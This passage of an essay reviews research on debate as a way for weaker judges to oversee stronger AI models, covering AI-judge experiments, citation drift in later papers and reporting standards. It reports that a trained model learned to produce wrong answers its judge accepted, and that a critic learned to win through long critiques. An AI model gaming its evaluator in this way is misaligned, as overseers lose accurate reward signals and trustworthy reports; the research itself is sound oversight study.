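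This scale let the team compare kinds of task, whereas each human debate study covered only one. Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but the researchers called consultancy a weak baseline because its adviser is so unreliable. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. It helped little or not at all on tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the judge had the same information as the debaters.

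The team also tried open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for whichever answer it prefers. Judges were equally convinced whether the adviser had chosen the right or wrong answer. Adding an opponent made judges much better at spotting a wrong choice and slightly worse at accepting a right one.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate as a source of reward labels, the right-or-wrong verdicts that developers could use to train a model. One model solved a programming problem or grid puzzle and defended its solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model, the judge, gave the verdict. They compared debate with open consultancy, which has no critic, and measured macro-F1, the average of two scores, one for how well the judge identifies right answers and one for wrong answers.

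Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points for three pairings of debater and judge, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no significant difference for the other two. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rounds added no measurable benefit.

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checks what the critic claims. This fits all five pairings, but five is a small sample. The 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles make the result for each pairing fairly precise, but they don't increase the number of pairings. Even if the critic's lead over the judge had nothing to do with the benefit, there would be a one in ten chance that the three pairings that benefited were the three with the largest leads. The researchers also considered two other explanations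 that did not fit, and trying several makes it more likely that one will fit by chance. They call their explanation a hypothesis and point out that they can't fully separate it from the models' general ability.

AI judges also let researchers study training itself, which can require far more judgments than people could supply. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems while a weaker, fixed model judged each attempt eight times. Without a critic, the trained model learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3% accuracy.

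The critic could write at most 150 words. In early trials without a limit, it learned to write long critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured them. Only an experiment with people could show whether human judges would be less impressed by length or would have other weaknesses that a critic would learn to exploit.

Collecting more AI judgments doesn't correct for differences between models and people. If a method helps AI judges 5 points more than it helps people, even a huge study with AI judges will overestimate the benefit to people by 5 points. That error is as large as the standard error of a human study with 200 independent judgments per condition.

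Carro and colleagues found signs of such a difference when they compared 507 decisions by people with more than 75,000 by AI models. Debate made people more accurate, but its effect on models varied. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% (p = 0.068). The paper's title says weaker AI models do not correct their judgments through debate, which is too strong, since one of them improved significantly. People also started at 41%, so they had many more mistakes to correct. Still, two models with the same initial accuracy moved in opposite directions, so a team that used only one in place of people could have concluded either that debate helps or that it does not.

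Training may explain part of the difference. Kenton and colleagues suggested in 2024 that developers train models mostly to answer questions directly, so models get less practice at judging debates. They recommended studies with human judges for comparison. Rahman and colleagues tried to make AI judges more like people by giving them personas, and concluded that debate was especially promising with such judges. A persona can give a model a set of beliefs, but the model may not revise those beliefs as a person would. AI judges are better suited to narrowing a long list of designs before people test the few that remain.

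### How two findings changed in later papers

Bowman and colleagues called their experiment a proof of concept and listed its limitations. Their introduction says oversight will probably require "extracting trustworthy information from untrustworthy models". *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) uses nearly the same phrase to describe what participants did, which presents a goal as a finding. But the 2024 paper also calls the experiment a "first proof of concept" in the same passage, so readers would still learn that it was preliminary.

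*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists the experiment among references for supervision through debate. Participants chatted with a single model and never saw a debate, although Bowman and colleagues discussed debate as a technique for others to test. The citation could lead readers to count the experiment as evidence for debate, though it doesn't exaggerate the experiment's result.

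Other papers describe the experiment accurately. Elasky and colleagues say it studied whether models can help non-experts approximate expert judgment, without implying that it settled the question. Kenton and colleagues (2024) note that the experiment used an answer key in place of experts. Recchia and colleagues name both tasks when they report that people working with the model did better than either did alone.

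Michael and colleagues worded their debate finding in two different ways within the original paper. In the abstract, they wrote that debate can help a judge "more reliably identify the truth" than consultancy can. At the end of the introduction, they wrote that debate can allow a judge to "effectively determine the answers" to questions beyond the judge's own ability. The second claim is about how well judges did overall, and they were wrong in about one debate in six.

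The paper's result for AI debaters changed more when later papers cited it, from inconclusive to negative. Michael and colleagues detected no significant difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing, but their data were compatible with an advantage of up to 10 points for debate. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues described debate with GPT-4 as "ineffective", and the 2026 paper with the same lead author says that earlier work found debate effective with strong human debaters "but not GPT-4 debaters".

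Four other papers included an important condition when they cited the human result. Elasky and colleagues, Carro and colleagues, and *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) mention that the debaters had a text the judge lacked. Recchia and colleagues mention that the consultant was right only half the time. None of the four gives the number of judges or the uncertainty, so readers don't learn that the evidence came from 19 people and had a p-value of 0.04.

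This handful of citations illustrates how a finding can change, and doesn't measure how often it happens.

### A count from explainable AI

More systematic evidence about authors' own conclusions comes from a related field, explainable AI. Researchers in this field build tools that explain an AI system's outputs, and sometimes test whether the explanations help users. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 such user studies published between January 2012 and July 2022.

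Of the 220 papers, 194 (88%) gave no justification for their sample size, even though a budget limit or consistency with earlier studies would have counted as one. And 150 (68%) drew at least one conclusion about people or users in general, or otherwise wrote as though the result held everywhere; 127 of these had not justified their sample size. Among 152 studies aimed at ordinary users, 107 showed no sign of having asked participants about their technical background, which can affect how people respond to explanations.

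A paper counted as drawing a broad conclusion if it contained even one sweeping sentence, however careful the authors were elsewhere. Verb tense could make the difference, since "people prefer" counted as broad and "participants preferred" did not. Some authors probably write in the present tense out of habit, so the 68% is a better measure of how broadly papers were worded than of what their authors believed.

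Peters and Carman also tested whether broader claims came with larger samples. In the 126 purely quantitative papers, the correlation was 0.17 (p = 0.061), which they reported as no evidence of a link. When they excluded papers that had not been peer reviewed, it was 0.21 (p = 0.027). These similar results both suggest a weak link. Their later article, *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI*, describes the data more accurately when it says that the breadth of claims was "only poorly correlated" with sample size.

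Only 11 of the 220 studies were presented as preliminary or exploratory. The true share in the field is probably higher, because the review excluded papers with only a preliminary analysis. Most research in the field doesn't involve users at all, as Suh, Hurley and colleagues report in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Alignment researchers face similar costs and pressure to make their results sound important, but the percentages may differ in their field.

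### Opening a line of research

Researchers who run small studies can argue that an early study is meant to start a line of research rather than settle a question. Irving and colleagues had run only a basic experiment with images of handwritten digits when they proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They said it would take significant research to learn whether debate works with human judges. Bowman and colleagues planned to start with simplified experiments and remove the simplifications as promising techniques emerged.

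Later work supports this defence. Michael and colleagues listed as a limitation that their judges had no strong opinions beforehand, and two later teams grouped judges by their beliefs. Michael and colleagues also noted that their debaters' only advantage was access to a text, and Kenton and colleagues later tested other kinds of advantage with AI judges. Bowman shared the data from the 2022 experiment, which let Recchia and colleagues look for another explanation of its success.

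However, the reply justifies running a small study, but not citing it as if later work had confirmed it. Follow-up studies often change the task, the model and the judges at once, so they raise new questions without making the original estimate more precise. Some important comparisons also remain untested. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published study in which an oversight method gave human judges an advantage over open consultancy with a leading model. Elasky and colleagues have since found such an advantage, but with AI judges.

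Pooling results can help when studies address similar enough questions. Weighting the four human comparisons of debate and consultancy by their precision gives debate an average advantage of about 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 6 to 14. Adding the GPT-4 sessions from 2023 lowers the average to about 9. The interval is narrower than any single study's, but it is somewhat too narrow because it doesn't fully account for repeated judgments by the same people. Pooling also can't correct for the use of an unreliable consultant in all the studies.

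Better reporting would make studies easier to pool and cite. Peters and Carman recommend that journals require authors to justify their sample sizes, report participants' relevant background and state how far their results generalize. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose similar reporting for companies that deploy AI agents. A company would use one set of cases to choose a rule for when a person must review the agent's work, then test that rule on new cases. It would report the reliability, statistical confidence, cost and amount of human review, along with the assumptions behind them.

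In an example covering 750 clinical-audit cases, two systems had nearly equal accuracy on their own (72.8% and 72.5%). To reach 76% accuracy, people had to review 39% of the first system's cases but only 30% of the second's. These figures assume a level of human reviewer performance that a company would need a user study to check. A research team could choose an oversight tool with one group of participants and test it with another.

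Under Peters and Carman's principles, the 2023 debate result might read: "Among 19 people at New York University, judges who couldn't see the story were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, in which the consultant was wrong half the time. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was about 0 to 21 percentage points." This is much longer than the wording in the paper's introduction, "debate helps judges find truth", but later authors could repeat it without overstating the result.
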